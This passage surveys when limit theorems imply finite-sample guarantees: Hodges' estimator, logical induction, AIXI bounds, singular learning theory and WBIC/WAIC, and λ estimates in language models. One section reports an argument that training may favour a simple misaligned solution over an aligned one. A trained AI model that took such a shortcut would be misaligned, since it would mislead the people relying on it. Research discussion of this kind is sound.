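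For any fixed θ, the rule looks like an improvement with no drawback as n grows, because in the limit it is better than the sample mean at θ = 0 and just as good everywhere else. If θ is 0, the sample mean is typically about n^(−1/2) in size, far below the threshold, so the rule almost always returns exactly 0. If θ is anything else, the threshold eventually drops well below |θ|, and from then on the rule nearly always returns the sample mean.

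Now take n = 10,000 and θ = 0.1. The threshold is also 0.1, so the sample mean falls below it half the time. The rule then returns 0, for a squared error of 0.01, which is 100 times the sample mean's expected squared error of 0.0001. Averaged over both halves, the rule's error is about 50 times that of the sample mean. The table gives this ratio for other sample sizes:

| n | θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 | θ = n^(−1/4) |
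|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 1.0 | 158.6 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 1.0 | 500.5 |

For the two fixed values of θ, the ratio approaches its predicted limit, although for θ = 0.1 it gets much worse first. In the last column, θ shrinks with the threshold, and the ratio grows without bound. The rule becomes safe only once n is well above 1/θ⁴, which is 10,000 for θ = 0.1 and 100 million for θ = 0.01. The rate of convergence therefore depends on the quantity the user is trying to estimate.

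Many modern estimators have the same fault, as Leeb and Pötscher (2007) show in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*. Statisticians often want a method that detects which regression coefficients are zero and sets them to zero, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample size n grows. Leeb and Pötscher prove that the worst-case squared error of any such method, multiplied by n, goes to infinity, while the same quantity stays bounded for ordinary least squares.

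To prove this, suppose the true coefficient is s/√n for some fixed number s. However large n gets, data generated with this coefficient can't be reliably distinguished from data generated with a coefficient of zero. A method that almost always returns zero when the truth is zero must therefore almost always return zero here too. Its squared error is then s²/n, or s² after multiplying by n, and s can be as large as we like. The theorem also covers estimates computed after choosing a model by a standard rule, the Bayesian information criterion.

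Simulations that test only fixed cases can miss poor worst-case performance. The original simulations of SCAD, a popular method, used a single set of true coefficients, which happened to suit it. Leeb and Pötscher tested SCAD on a range of nearby coefficients, including some close to but not equal to zero. When they tuned it to find true zeros, its worst-case performance relative to maximum likelihood got worse as the sample grew.

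### Logical induction

Someone who knows θ can at least calculate when Hodges' rule becomes safe. Logical induction is a case where no such calculation is possible.

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so the probability axioms require a reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who has not yet computed the digit can't meet that standard. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask what such a reasoner should believe in the meantime.

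"Logical Induction" treats the probability of a sentence on day n as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares, and they must compute their day-n strategy in time polynomial in n. Their trades must also vary continuously with the prices, which ensures that workable prices exist even for a sentence about its own price. A trader exploits the market if, across every outcome left open by the theorems proved so far, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

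A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader exploits it. For example, a market fails the criterion if it prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, because a trader can buy one share a day and, once the proof appears, gain 50 cents on every share. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor for any deductive process.

Logical induction recovers the probability axioms in the limit. Every price must converge, because if one kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. A theorem's price must converge to 1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it for less after the proof appeared. A refutable sentence's price must converge to 0 for the same reason. If the theory proves that two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" must approach the sum of their prices,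 or a trader could profit from the difference. These conditions make the limiting prices a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of settling the theory's open questions.

Garrabrant and colleagues think the main appeal of the logical induction criterion is how early it leads to reasonable beliefs. They point out that an earlier algorithm, by Abram Demski, also becomes coherent in the limit, so this recovery does not set logical induction apart.

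### Why no program can compute the rate

Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence, a day after which its price stays within 25 cents of the limit. We could run the market until that day and read off the price. Every provable sentence would then cost more than 75 cents and every refutable one less than 25 cents. This would give us a program S that sorts all sentences into "high" and "low", with every provable sentence in "high" and every refutable one in "low". (Sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute could go in either.)

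No such program S can exist. If it did, we could write a program d that runs S on the sentence "d outputs 1", then outputs 0 if S returns "high" and 1 if S returns "low". In the first case, the theory refutes the sentence, so S should have returned "low". In the second, the theory proves the sentence, so S should have returned "high".

For the same reason, this recovery can't be exact on any finite day. Each day's prices are computable, so if they ever satisfied the axioms for every sentence, a program could use them to do the sorting that no program can do.

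Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, because they assume a rate only for theorems. Let f(φ, ε) be a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε, provided φ is a theorem. If f were computable, a program could run two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and one for a day after f(φ, ε), for some ε, on which the price was 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. The program could then decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is also impossible.

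This proof relies on the fact that the price of an unprovable sentence never converges to 1. If it did, the price of the sentence's negation would converge to 0. A trader could then buy one share of the negation at 50 cents, one at 25 cents, one at 12.5 cents and so on. It would spend at most a dollar on an unlimited number of shares, all of which would pay out in some world that the theorems never rule out.

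The result applies to every logical inductor over a theory that can represent computable functions. Better algorithms may improve the prices, but they can't make the rate computable.

### What holds at finite times

The strongest results about finite times concern sequences of sentences. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for input n is to run it, which takes longer and longer as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price on day n for the claim about input n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs take. Similarly, if exactly one of three claims must hold for each n, the sum of their prices on day n approaches 1, even while the prices don't indicate which claim is true.

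The inductor's prices thus get further and further ahead of the proofs, but only after some unknown day N. Garrabrant and colleagues state that N may be arbitrarily large. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A market that gives every sentence a price of 0 for the first billion days can still be a logical inductor, so no finite record of prices can show that a market fails the criterion.

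Their particular algorithm does limit what traders can earn. It combines all the traders into one fund, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b), and chooses prices that keep the fund's total winnings below a fixed amount. Trader k can therefore never earn more than a constant times 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 50 with a budget of $10, this is a constant times about 10¹⁸ dollars. Even this bound limits only how much a trader earns, not when. A trader who buys underpriced theorems may use up its budget and have to wait for the proofs, and meanwhile the market can go on mispricing other theorems.

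*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists gaps in the theory of logical induction, including the lack of effective estimates of how much computation a logical inductor needs. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence, and note that limiting an inductor's traders to simpler programs would make it run faster but leave it less capable.

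*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends some of these ideas from beliefs to decisions. Its criterion applies to an agent that faces one decision after another and follows hypotheses that recommend options and promise rewards. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further short of the promises. The agent must also not overestimate its rewards on average in the limit.

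Agents with limited computing power per decision can meet this criterion. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a known payment and a payment equal to some remote binary digit of π. If it can't predict the digits, it eventually learns to choose the digit when the known payment is below ½ and the known payment when it is above ½. But it may choose badly for an arbitrarily long finite time before it learns this. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a theory of how best to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem "cannot exist". "Bounded" in the title refers to the agent's computing power, not its learning time.

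Sometimes a rate is missing only because nobody has found it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes programs that cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they can prove that the other player will cooperate. Two copies of such a program that search only proofs up to length k cooperate once k is large enough, and Levine asks how large k must be. An explicit polynomial bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". No known theorem rules out such a bound, whereas logical induction's missing rate is provably uncomputable.

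### AIXI and sequence prediction

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized reinforcement-learning agent, recovers optimal sequence prediction exactly in one setting and with a much weaker guarantee in another. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* first considers an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment. The environment is a sequence of bits, and the agent guesses each next bit, earning a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The guesses don't affect the sequence, so the agent can't gain later reward by giving up reward now. It therefore guesses the more probable bit each time, as the optimal predictor does.

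AIXI is not given the environment, so it uses a universal mixture of every program that could be generating its observations, weighting each program of length ℓ by 2^(−ℓ). Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence.

For a pure predictor with such a mixture, the number of errors is at most about K. The predictor guesses the bit with more weight, so each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after E errors at most 2^(−E) is left. The true program makes no errors, so its weight of 2^(−K) always remains, and E can't exceed K.

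This argument fails for AIXI because its programs predict rewards for actions. One program may predict a reward for both guesses and another for neither, so the guess with more weight may have far less than half of the total. Its weight is only guaranteed to be at least that of the right guess, which includes the true program's 2^(−K). Each error therefore removes at least 2^(−K) from a total of at most 1, so the bound is 2^K errors. For a sequence with K = 20, the bound rises from about 20 errors to about a million (both up to constants).

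AIXI may well make fewer errors than the 2^K bound allows. Like Kosoy's first regret bound for linear bandits, the 2^K bound may reflect the method of proof more than the agent's performance. Hutter expected a bound proportional to K but could not prove one, nor could he construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than that. The 2^K proof covers only deterministic sequences and an agent that maximizes its next reward, which Hutter considers inadequate for the full model.

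In other environments the exponential bound is unavoidable. Suppose only one of 2²⁰ actions earns a reward and nothing indicates which. Any agent may have to try 1,048,575 wrong actions first. Hutter concludes that no useful general bound for active agents can depend on K alone. An exponential bound becomes useful only once the agent's observations have revealed most of the environment. If only 3 bits remain unknown, it allows about 8 more errors, up to constants. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still treats the extension of the optimality theorems from prediction to AIXI as hypothetical.

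### Which quantity, what rate, uniformly over what?

What a limit claim implies for finite cases depends on which quantity converges. The squared error of Hodges' estimator shrinks uniformly, because its worst case is never much more than 1/√n. Someone who needs a squared error below 0.01 can therefore rely on it with 10,000 measurements. Only the comparison with the sample mean fails to converge uniformly. Hutter gives a more drastic example, in which the agent's first action leads either to a reward at every later step or to no further reward. An agent that picks the wrong action has made only one bad decision, so its share of bad decisions goes to zero even though it never receives another reward.

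A bound on the number of errors a predictor makes does not limit how late those errors can occur. A predictor that makes at most 20 errors can make the last one after a million correct guesses.

When no computable rate of convergence exists, a weaker guarantee may still hold. Suppose a sequence never decreases and stays between 0 and 1, and its steps are divided into blocks of 1,000. The sequence must rise by less than 0.1 in at least one of the first 11 blocks, since otherwise the total rise would exceed 1. Such a block therefore occurs within the first 11,000 steps, but we don't know which one it is, or whether the sequence will rise by 0.1 or more in a later block. *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) derives computable bounds of this kind, known as metastable rates, for random processes. These rates depend only on a bound on the expected values of the process,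 so the same rate can apply to many different processes.

The range of cases that a limit result covers matters as much as its rate of convergence. AIXI's predictions converge to the truth along the history it actually produces, but to choose well, it also needs accurate predictions for the actions it doesn't take. Hutter shows that AIXI's choices become nearly optimal if it looks only a bounded number of steps ahead and its prediction errors for untaken actions are at most a constant times those for taken ones. Some relevant environments violate the condition on errors.

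Bayesian convergence theorems have a less visible restriction, because they usually guarantee convergence only "with probability one" according to the agent's own prior. Philosophers have objected that this guarantee could hide failures, since it ignores any set of data sequences to which the prior gives probability zero. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) answers that, for the theorem it studies, convergence succeeds on exactly the data sequences that pass a precise test of randomness from computability theory. This makes the exclusions less arbitrary, but no finite amount of data can show that a sequence will pass the test.

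## Does singular learning theory recover the Bayesian information criterion?

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a standard rule for choosing between models. It scores a model by how badly its best parameters fit the data, plus a penalty of (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and log is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. (Many textbooks double both terms, which doesn't change the ranking.) The penalty is too large for neural networks, because many of their parameters are redundant. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces d/2 with a number λ. In ordinary models λ equals d/2, and in neural networks it is usually smaller.

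### The free energy of a model

A Bayesian compares models by asking how probable each one made the data in advance. Let φ(w) be the prior over the parameters w, and let Lₙ(w) be the loss, meaning the average negative log-likelihood per data point. The probability is

Zₙ = ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Zₙ is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, and Fₙ = −log Zₙ is the Bayesian free energy. A lower free energy means a better model.

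Suppose a sequence of 100 coin tosses contains 70 heads. A model in which the coin is fair has a free energy of 69.31 nats. A model in which the chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 has a free energy of 63.26 nats, so the data are about 430 times as probable under this model. With the chance of heads set to 0.7, the second model's total loss is 61.09 nats. Its free energy is 2.17 nats higher than this because the chance of heads isn't known in advance, and BIC estimates the difference as ½ log 100, or 2.30 nats.

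In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2013) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which means that moving the parameters in any direction changes the distribution at a nonzero rate. All other models are singular.

A normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean w is regular. If we write w as a product ab of two parameters, the model becomes singular, because a = 2, b = 3 gives the same distribution as a = 1, b = 6. If the true mean is 0, every point on the two axes of the (a, b) plane gives the true distribution. The product model is roughly the smallest possible neural network, with a as the weight into a hidden unit and b as the weight out of it.

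### Where (d/2) log n comes from

Laplace's method approximates Zₙ for a regular model. Let ŵ be the parameters that fit the data best. The loss has no slope there, so close to ŵ it is approximately quadratic:

nLₙ(w) ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. As n grows, the integrand becomes so sharply peaked that only a small region around ŵ matters, and the prior is nearly constant across that region. This leaves a Gaussian integral:

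Zₙ ≈ e^(−nLₙ(ŵ)) · φ(ŵ) · (2π/n)^(d/2) · (det H)^(−1/2)

Taking −log of both sides gives

Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + [½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ)]

BIC keeps the first two terms and drops the bracket, which does not grow with n. The penalty comes from the width of the peak, which is about 1/√n in each of d directions. The peak therefore takes up about n^(−d/2) of the volume the parameters could have occupied, and −log of that fraction is the penalty, (d/2) log n.

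The gap between the free energy and BIC doesn't shrink to zero as the number of tosses grows. It is small when 70% of the tosses are heads. But for 99 heads in 100 tosses, the free energy is 9.22 and BIC gives 7.90, a gap of 1.32 nats, and if the share of heads stays at 99%, the gap approaches 1.39 nats with more tosses. BIC's error becomes negligible only as a fraction of the penalty, which keeps growing.

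The derivation fails for the model with mean ab. If the best fit is at a = b = 0, H is the zero matrix, and the formula divides by zero.

### Watanabe's formula

Watanabe's theory measures volume instead of curvature. Let K(w) be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's distribution at w, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) below ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

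for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, also known as the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When λ is small, a large share of the parameters remains nearly optimal even under a strict standard.

With n data points, it is hard to distinguish the truth from parameters whose K is below about 1/n. The evidence is therefore roughly e^(−nLₙ(w₀)) · V(1/n), where w₀ is an optimal parameter, and taking −log gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

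Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

The last term is random but stays bounded as n grows. The full proof must also handle the noise in the data. It uses the resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry, to find coordinates in which K is a product of even powers. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introduction to the theory, shows how to read off λ in these coordinates. For one parameter with K = w⁴, K is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/4), so λ is ¼, half its value for an ordinary parameter.

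For the model with mean ab and a true mean of 0, K is a²b²/2. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the area in which |ab| is below δ is 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)). Here δ is √(2ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. The next table compares the exact price of not knowing a and b with the two formulas, for a uniform prior and with the noise in the data averaged out:

| n | Exact price | λ log n − (m − 1) log log n | BIC's (d/2) log n |
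|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 4.61 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 2.38 | 9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 13.82 |

BIC's error keeps growing, while the error of Watanabe's formula levels off just below half a nat. But the log log term's effect on the growth rate fades very slowly. Between the last two rows, the exact penalty rises by only 0.42 per unit of log n, so estimating λ from that slope would give 0.42 instead of 0.5.

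### What the theory recovers

In a regular model, K is approximately quadratic around w₀, so the region where K < ε is approximately an ellipsoid. Each of its d radii is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), with no logarithmic factor. Therefore λ = d/2 and m = 1, the log log term disappears, and the penalty is BIC's (d/2) log n.

Singular learning theory recovers the coefficient of log n exactly, as d/2. The resulting approximation to the free energy is asymptotic, and in a weaker sense than usual, because the difference between the free energy and BIC stays bounded but need not vanish. The two derivations drop slightly different bounded terms. BIC measures the fit at ŵ, the best parameters for the data, and Watanabe's formula measures it at w₀, the best parameters for the true distribution. In a regular model that contains the truth, these fits differ by d/2 nats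 on average. This difference doesn't grow with n, but it is half a million nats for a model with a million parameters.

Recovering BIC tests singular learning theory only on regular models. Laplace's method already gives the right penalty for these models, so any sound theory of the free energy has to agree with it there. A much cruder rule, which replaces λ with half the rank of the Fisher information matrix, also recovers BIC. The rank counts the independent directions in which the distribution changes at a nonzero rate, and in a regular model it equals d. Distinguishing λ from such alternatives therefore requires a singular model, such as the one with mean ab. Its rank at the origin is 0, so the cruder rule gives no penalty, while the exact penalty in the table grows without limit.

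### Checking λ against exact evidence

The evidence integral can rarely be solved exactly for singular models, but *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) studies a family in which it has a closed form. Each model is a linear regression with d parameters and Gaussian noise. The parameters affect the predictions only through r independent combinations, so λ = r/2. BIC should therefore underestimate the log evidence by an amount that grows as ((d − r)/2) log n.

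Rao generated data with d = 6 at sample sizes from 50 upwards, and measured how the error in the log evidence changed for each unit of log n:

| r | Predicted slope of BIC's error | Measured slope | Measured slope using λ = r/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

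For r = 1 and a thousand data points, an error of 2.5 log n is about 17 nats, which understates the evidence by a factor of roughly 30 million. The slopes are a little noisy; in a separate comparison, a regular model gave a slope of 0.20 where the theory predicts zero.

A second experiment shows how much the bounded terms can matter. Rao described the same three-dimensional subspace with three columns of numbers and then with six:

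| | Three columns | Six columns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact log evidence | −297.53 | −297.76 |
| BIC | −293.80 | −301.75 |
| Using λ = 3/2 | −293.80 | −293.80 |

For the six-column version, BIC is 4 nats too low and the corrected formula is 4 nats too high, so correcting the penalty did not make the estimate more accurate. It did fix the comparison between the two descriptions. The exact evidence for them is almost equal, but BIC favours the shorter one by a factor of nearly 3,000.

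In Rao's regression models, λ and half the Fisher rank both equal r/2, so these models cannot be used to tell the two apart. *DSLT 1* calls such models minimally singular. Removing the redundant parameters leaves a regular model with r parameters, for which BIC works. The results therefore confirm how much BIC over-penalizes redundant parameters, but a careful user could have avoided the problem by counting only r parameters. Recounting does not help with the model whose mean is ab. The evidence is weaker for neural networks, where *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models.

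### WBIC and WAIC

The free energy formula requires λ, which depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) can be computed without knowing λ. It is the average of nLₙ(w) over a flattened posterior, proportional to e^(−βnLₙ(w)) φ(w), with inverse temperature β = 1/log n. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior.

The method works because the average of nLₙ(w) at inverse temperature β is the derivative, with respect to β, of the free energy at that temperature. This free energy is 0 at β = 0 and Fₙ at β = 1, so Fₙ is the mean of these averages over β from 0 to 1, and the average at some β in between equals Fₙ. For large n, the average at β exceeds nLₙ(w₀) by about λ/β. In a regular model, for example, each parameter contributes 1/(2β) to this excess. Setting β = 1/log n turns λ/β into λ log n, the penalty in the free energy formula.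 Watanabe proved that WBIC has the same leading terms as the free energy, even if the model is singular or does not contain the true distribution.

For the coin with 70 heads in 100 tosses, WBIC is 63.25, compared with an exact free energy of 63.26 and a BIC of 63.39. With 99 heads, WBIC is 8.74, still below the exact 9.22 but closer to it than BIC's 7.90. A coin is an easy case because one parameter describes it completely. In general, WBIC's error is guaranteed to be at most of order √(log n), so it may grow slowly with n.

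Watanabe's theory also asymptotically recovers the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which estimates how well a model will predict new data. AIC adds d/n to the training loss per data point, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) adds Vₙ/n to the training loss of the Bayesian prediction, where Vₙ is the posterior variance of each data point's log-likelihood, summed over the data. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, the posterior variance of the mean is about 1/n, so a data point at distance r from the mean contributes about r²/n. The average r² is 1, so Vₙ is about 1, which is the number of parameters. In any regular model that contains the truth, Vₙ approaches d on average as n grows, so WAIC's penalty approaches AIC's.

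In regular models, AIC is also asymptotically equivalent to leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each data point from all the others. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) proves that WAIC is asymptotically equivalent to the Bayesian version of cross-validation even in singular models. It also shows that the cross-validation error and the true generalization error, each measured above the best achievable loss, add up to about 2λ/n. When one is unusually low, the other is therefore unusually high, so an unusually low cross-validation error tends to understate the error on new data.

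WAIC and WBIC use posteriors at different temperatures, so computing both normally takes two rounds of sampling. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, connect them:

n·E[WAIC] = E[WBIC] − λ(log n − 1) + ν + o(1)

E denotes an average over datasets, and o(1) is an error term that vanishes as n grows. The singular fluctuation ν is proportional to the average of Vₙ at WBIC's temperature. Since λ is unknown, Hayashi and colleagues estimate it from how much nLₙ(w) varies across the WBIC samples. The estimate's error shrinks as 1/√(log n), so halving it can require going from a thousand data points to a trillion.

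Substituting the estimate into the equation gives an error bound that grows as √(log n). The bound still vanishes after division by n, so the result is a valid estimate of WAIC itself. But if two models fit equally well, their n·WAIC values differ only by the difference in their λ, which does not grow with n. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee that one round of sampling would rank them correctly.

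### Why alignment researchers care about λ

BIC gives one penalty for a whole model, but Watanabe's formula also applies to separate regions of the parameter space, and λ can differ between them. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) base an argument about alignment on this. They point out that methods such as fine-tuning and learning from human feedback work by changing the training data. Two networks can do equally well on that data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a theory that predicts which of these solutions training will produce.

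Suppose one region contains a simple but misaligned solution, and another a complex but aligned one. The aligned solution has a loss that is lower by ΔL per data point and a learning coefficient that is higher by Δλ. Ignoring lower-order terms, the posterior puts more probability on the misaligned solution as long as

n/log n < Δλ/ΔL

If Δλ is 100 and ΔL is 0.01 nats, the posterior favours the misaligned solution until n reaches about 117,000. So even training data that uniquely specifies the right behaviour could lead to a simplified version of it. In *Patterning* (2026), λ determines which of several equal-loss solutions the posterior favours, which is one reason the paper targets it with deliberate changes to the training data.

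These uses depend on differences in λ within a single model. In a regular model, λ = d/2 in every region, so recovering BIC provides no evidence about such differences.

### Bayesian posteriors and gradient descent

Neural networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a small batch of data, rather than sampled from a Bayesian posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters that are most probable under the posterior. They cite work by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers as evidence that the theory is still useful. During training, these networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and later moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. A Bayesian posterior would shift in the same order as n grew. No theorem yet justifies this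 analogy between training steps and data points.

Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory, does not share this objection. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse argues that gradient descent is in practice quite similar to Bayesian sampling. One commenter objected that the difference matters much more than many people realize, and that without it nobody can explain why networks that can learn modular addition sometimes memorize the answers instead. Skalse replied that the memorizing solution also has some probability under the posterior, so the question is whether networks memorize much more or less often than the posterior implies. An experiment could in principle settle that for small networks.

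Skalse's own objection is that a low λ need not mean a simple function. The post's example is a polynomial in which the coefficient of each power of x is a product of parameters, with more parameters for higher powers. Skalse says this makes x⁴ the solution with the lowest λ. By the volume rule, however, every power of x has λ = 5/2, because each squared product contributes ½ whether its target is 0 or 1.

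A smaller model does make Skalse's point. Take

f(x) = 1 + g(w)(x² − 1), with g(w) = 1 − (1 − w)³

and a single parameter w, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the function is the constant 1, and at w = 1 it is x². If the constant is the truth, λ is ½, but if x² is the truth, λ is only 1/6. All values of w fit the data point (1, 1) perfectly. A Bayesian who has seen only that point gives a probability of 21.5% to values of g within 0.01 of x², and 0.3% to values within 0.01 of the constant.

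Daniel Murfet, who later co-wrote *You Are What You Eat*, accepted in reply that such models exist. He separated the question of how models with too many parameters can generalize well at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering the first, apart from open issues such as the relation between SGD and the posterior, but is far from answering the second. He also agreed that some popular accounts had led readers to think otherwise. Skalse said the second question was the point of the criticism. The second question also matters more for alignment, because the argument about simple misaligned solutions assumes that the shortcuts people worry about have a low λ.

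Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorem but doubts that it applies at realistic amounts of data. *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* studies a truly singular model, a two-layer network with 256 parameters whose target is the zero function. Any function the network computes is a sum of components whose sizes shrink almost exponentially, and n data points reveal only the components whose squared size is above roughly 1/n. Vaintrob argues that the effective λ therefore grows roughly as (log n)² and reaches its limit only at astronomically large n, and a sampling experiment showed such growth. After readers pointed out that the post overstated the limiting value, Vaintrob conceded the error but kept the main argument. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), also by Vaintrob, adds that real networks may be only nearly singular.

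The best theoretical link between SGD and λ so far comes from Larsson (2026), *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. It models SGD as a process that moves downhill while random noise pushes it equally in all directions. The process can keep drifting along the set of zero-loss parameters after the loss reaches zero. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, λ is ½ on the x-axis, where the loss rises as y², and ¼ on the y-axis, where it rises as x⁴. Larsson's analysis suggests that a process starting on the x-axis moves randomly along it until it hits the origin, then stays on the y-axis. This is because the valley around the x-axis widens towards the origin, and random motion tends to drift towards the wider part.

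This drift generally leads towards lower λ, the same regions that the posterior favours. But Larsson does not prove that the process converges to the proposed limit. The noise in real SGD is not equally strong in all directions, and the proof excludes networks with non-analytic activations, such as ReLU. The limits also differ, since Larsson fixes the dataset and lets the learning rate go to zero, while Watanabe lets the amount of data grow.

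### Measuring λ in language models

Researchers estimate λ in a trained network by a local version of the idea behind WBIC. They start at the trained parameters w*, sample nearby parameters from a flattened posterior with an added pull towards w*, and compute

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*))

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies this estimator to the Pythia family of language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters.

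The estimate of λ depends on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a larger nβ keeps the samples closer to w* and reduces the bias, but makes the estimate noisier. A smaller nβ lets the samples escape into other regions. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), the estimate for a small network was 116.7 ± 2.2 after careful calibration, and 157 ± 57 with fixed settings, which the paper found did not transfer. The estimate for one inactive unit was negative, even though λ cannot be negative.

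Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked the estimator on Pythia-1B. They studied the model's bracket matching at 154 points during training and measured each of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks separately. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained network. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull, not the loss.

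Ji and colleagues drew samples only from a region where the predictions barely change. The loss there is almost exactly quadratic. At one representative setting, terms beyond the quadratic changed the estimate by about 0.03%. In a quadratic valley, λ̂ is a smoothed count of the steep directions, each contributing about ½. This makes it a soft version of half the Fisher rank, the crude rule that also recovers BIC. The count does not settle on a fixed value, because the curvatures form a continuous range without a gap and raising the inverse temperature keeps adding directions. These measurements do not show a definite λ for the components of Pythia-1B, or any effect that curvature cannot explain.

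The estimates still carry information about the network. At the end of training, they ranked its 144 components in much the same order as a direct test that removes each component and measures how much the predictions change. The rank correlation was 0.64, but it fell to 0.16 when the researchers used brackets in natural text instead of artificial strings.

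## When does a framework recover only the form of an old result?

BIC and Watanabe's formula both estimate the free energy of a model, so researchers can check them against the same exact values. In a structural recovery, by contrast, the framework and the old result share an equation, but its terms may refer to entirely different quantities in each. A claim that holds for one may therefore fail for the other.

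### Bayes' rule and natural selection

The discrete replicator equation describes how natural selection changes a population. Suppose type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population, and let its fitness fᵢ be the average number of individuals that each member contributes to the next generation. The type's next share is

xᵢ′ = xᵢfᵢ / Σⱼxⱼfⱼ

Bayes' rule gives hypothesis Hᵢ, after evidence E, the probability

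P(Hᵢ|E) = P(Hᵢ)P(E|Hᵢ) / ΣⱼP(Hⱼ)P(E|Hⱼ)

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently pointed out that these formulas have the same form. Population shares take the place of prior probabilities, and fitness takes the place of the likelihood P(E|Hᵢ), the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. The following calculation works for both:

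| Weight | Multiplier | Product | New weight (product ÷ 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

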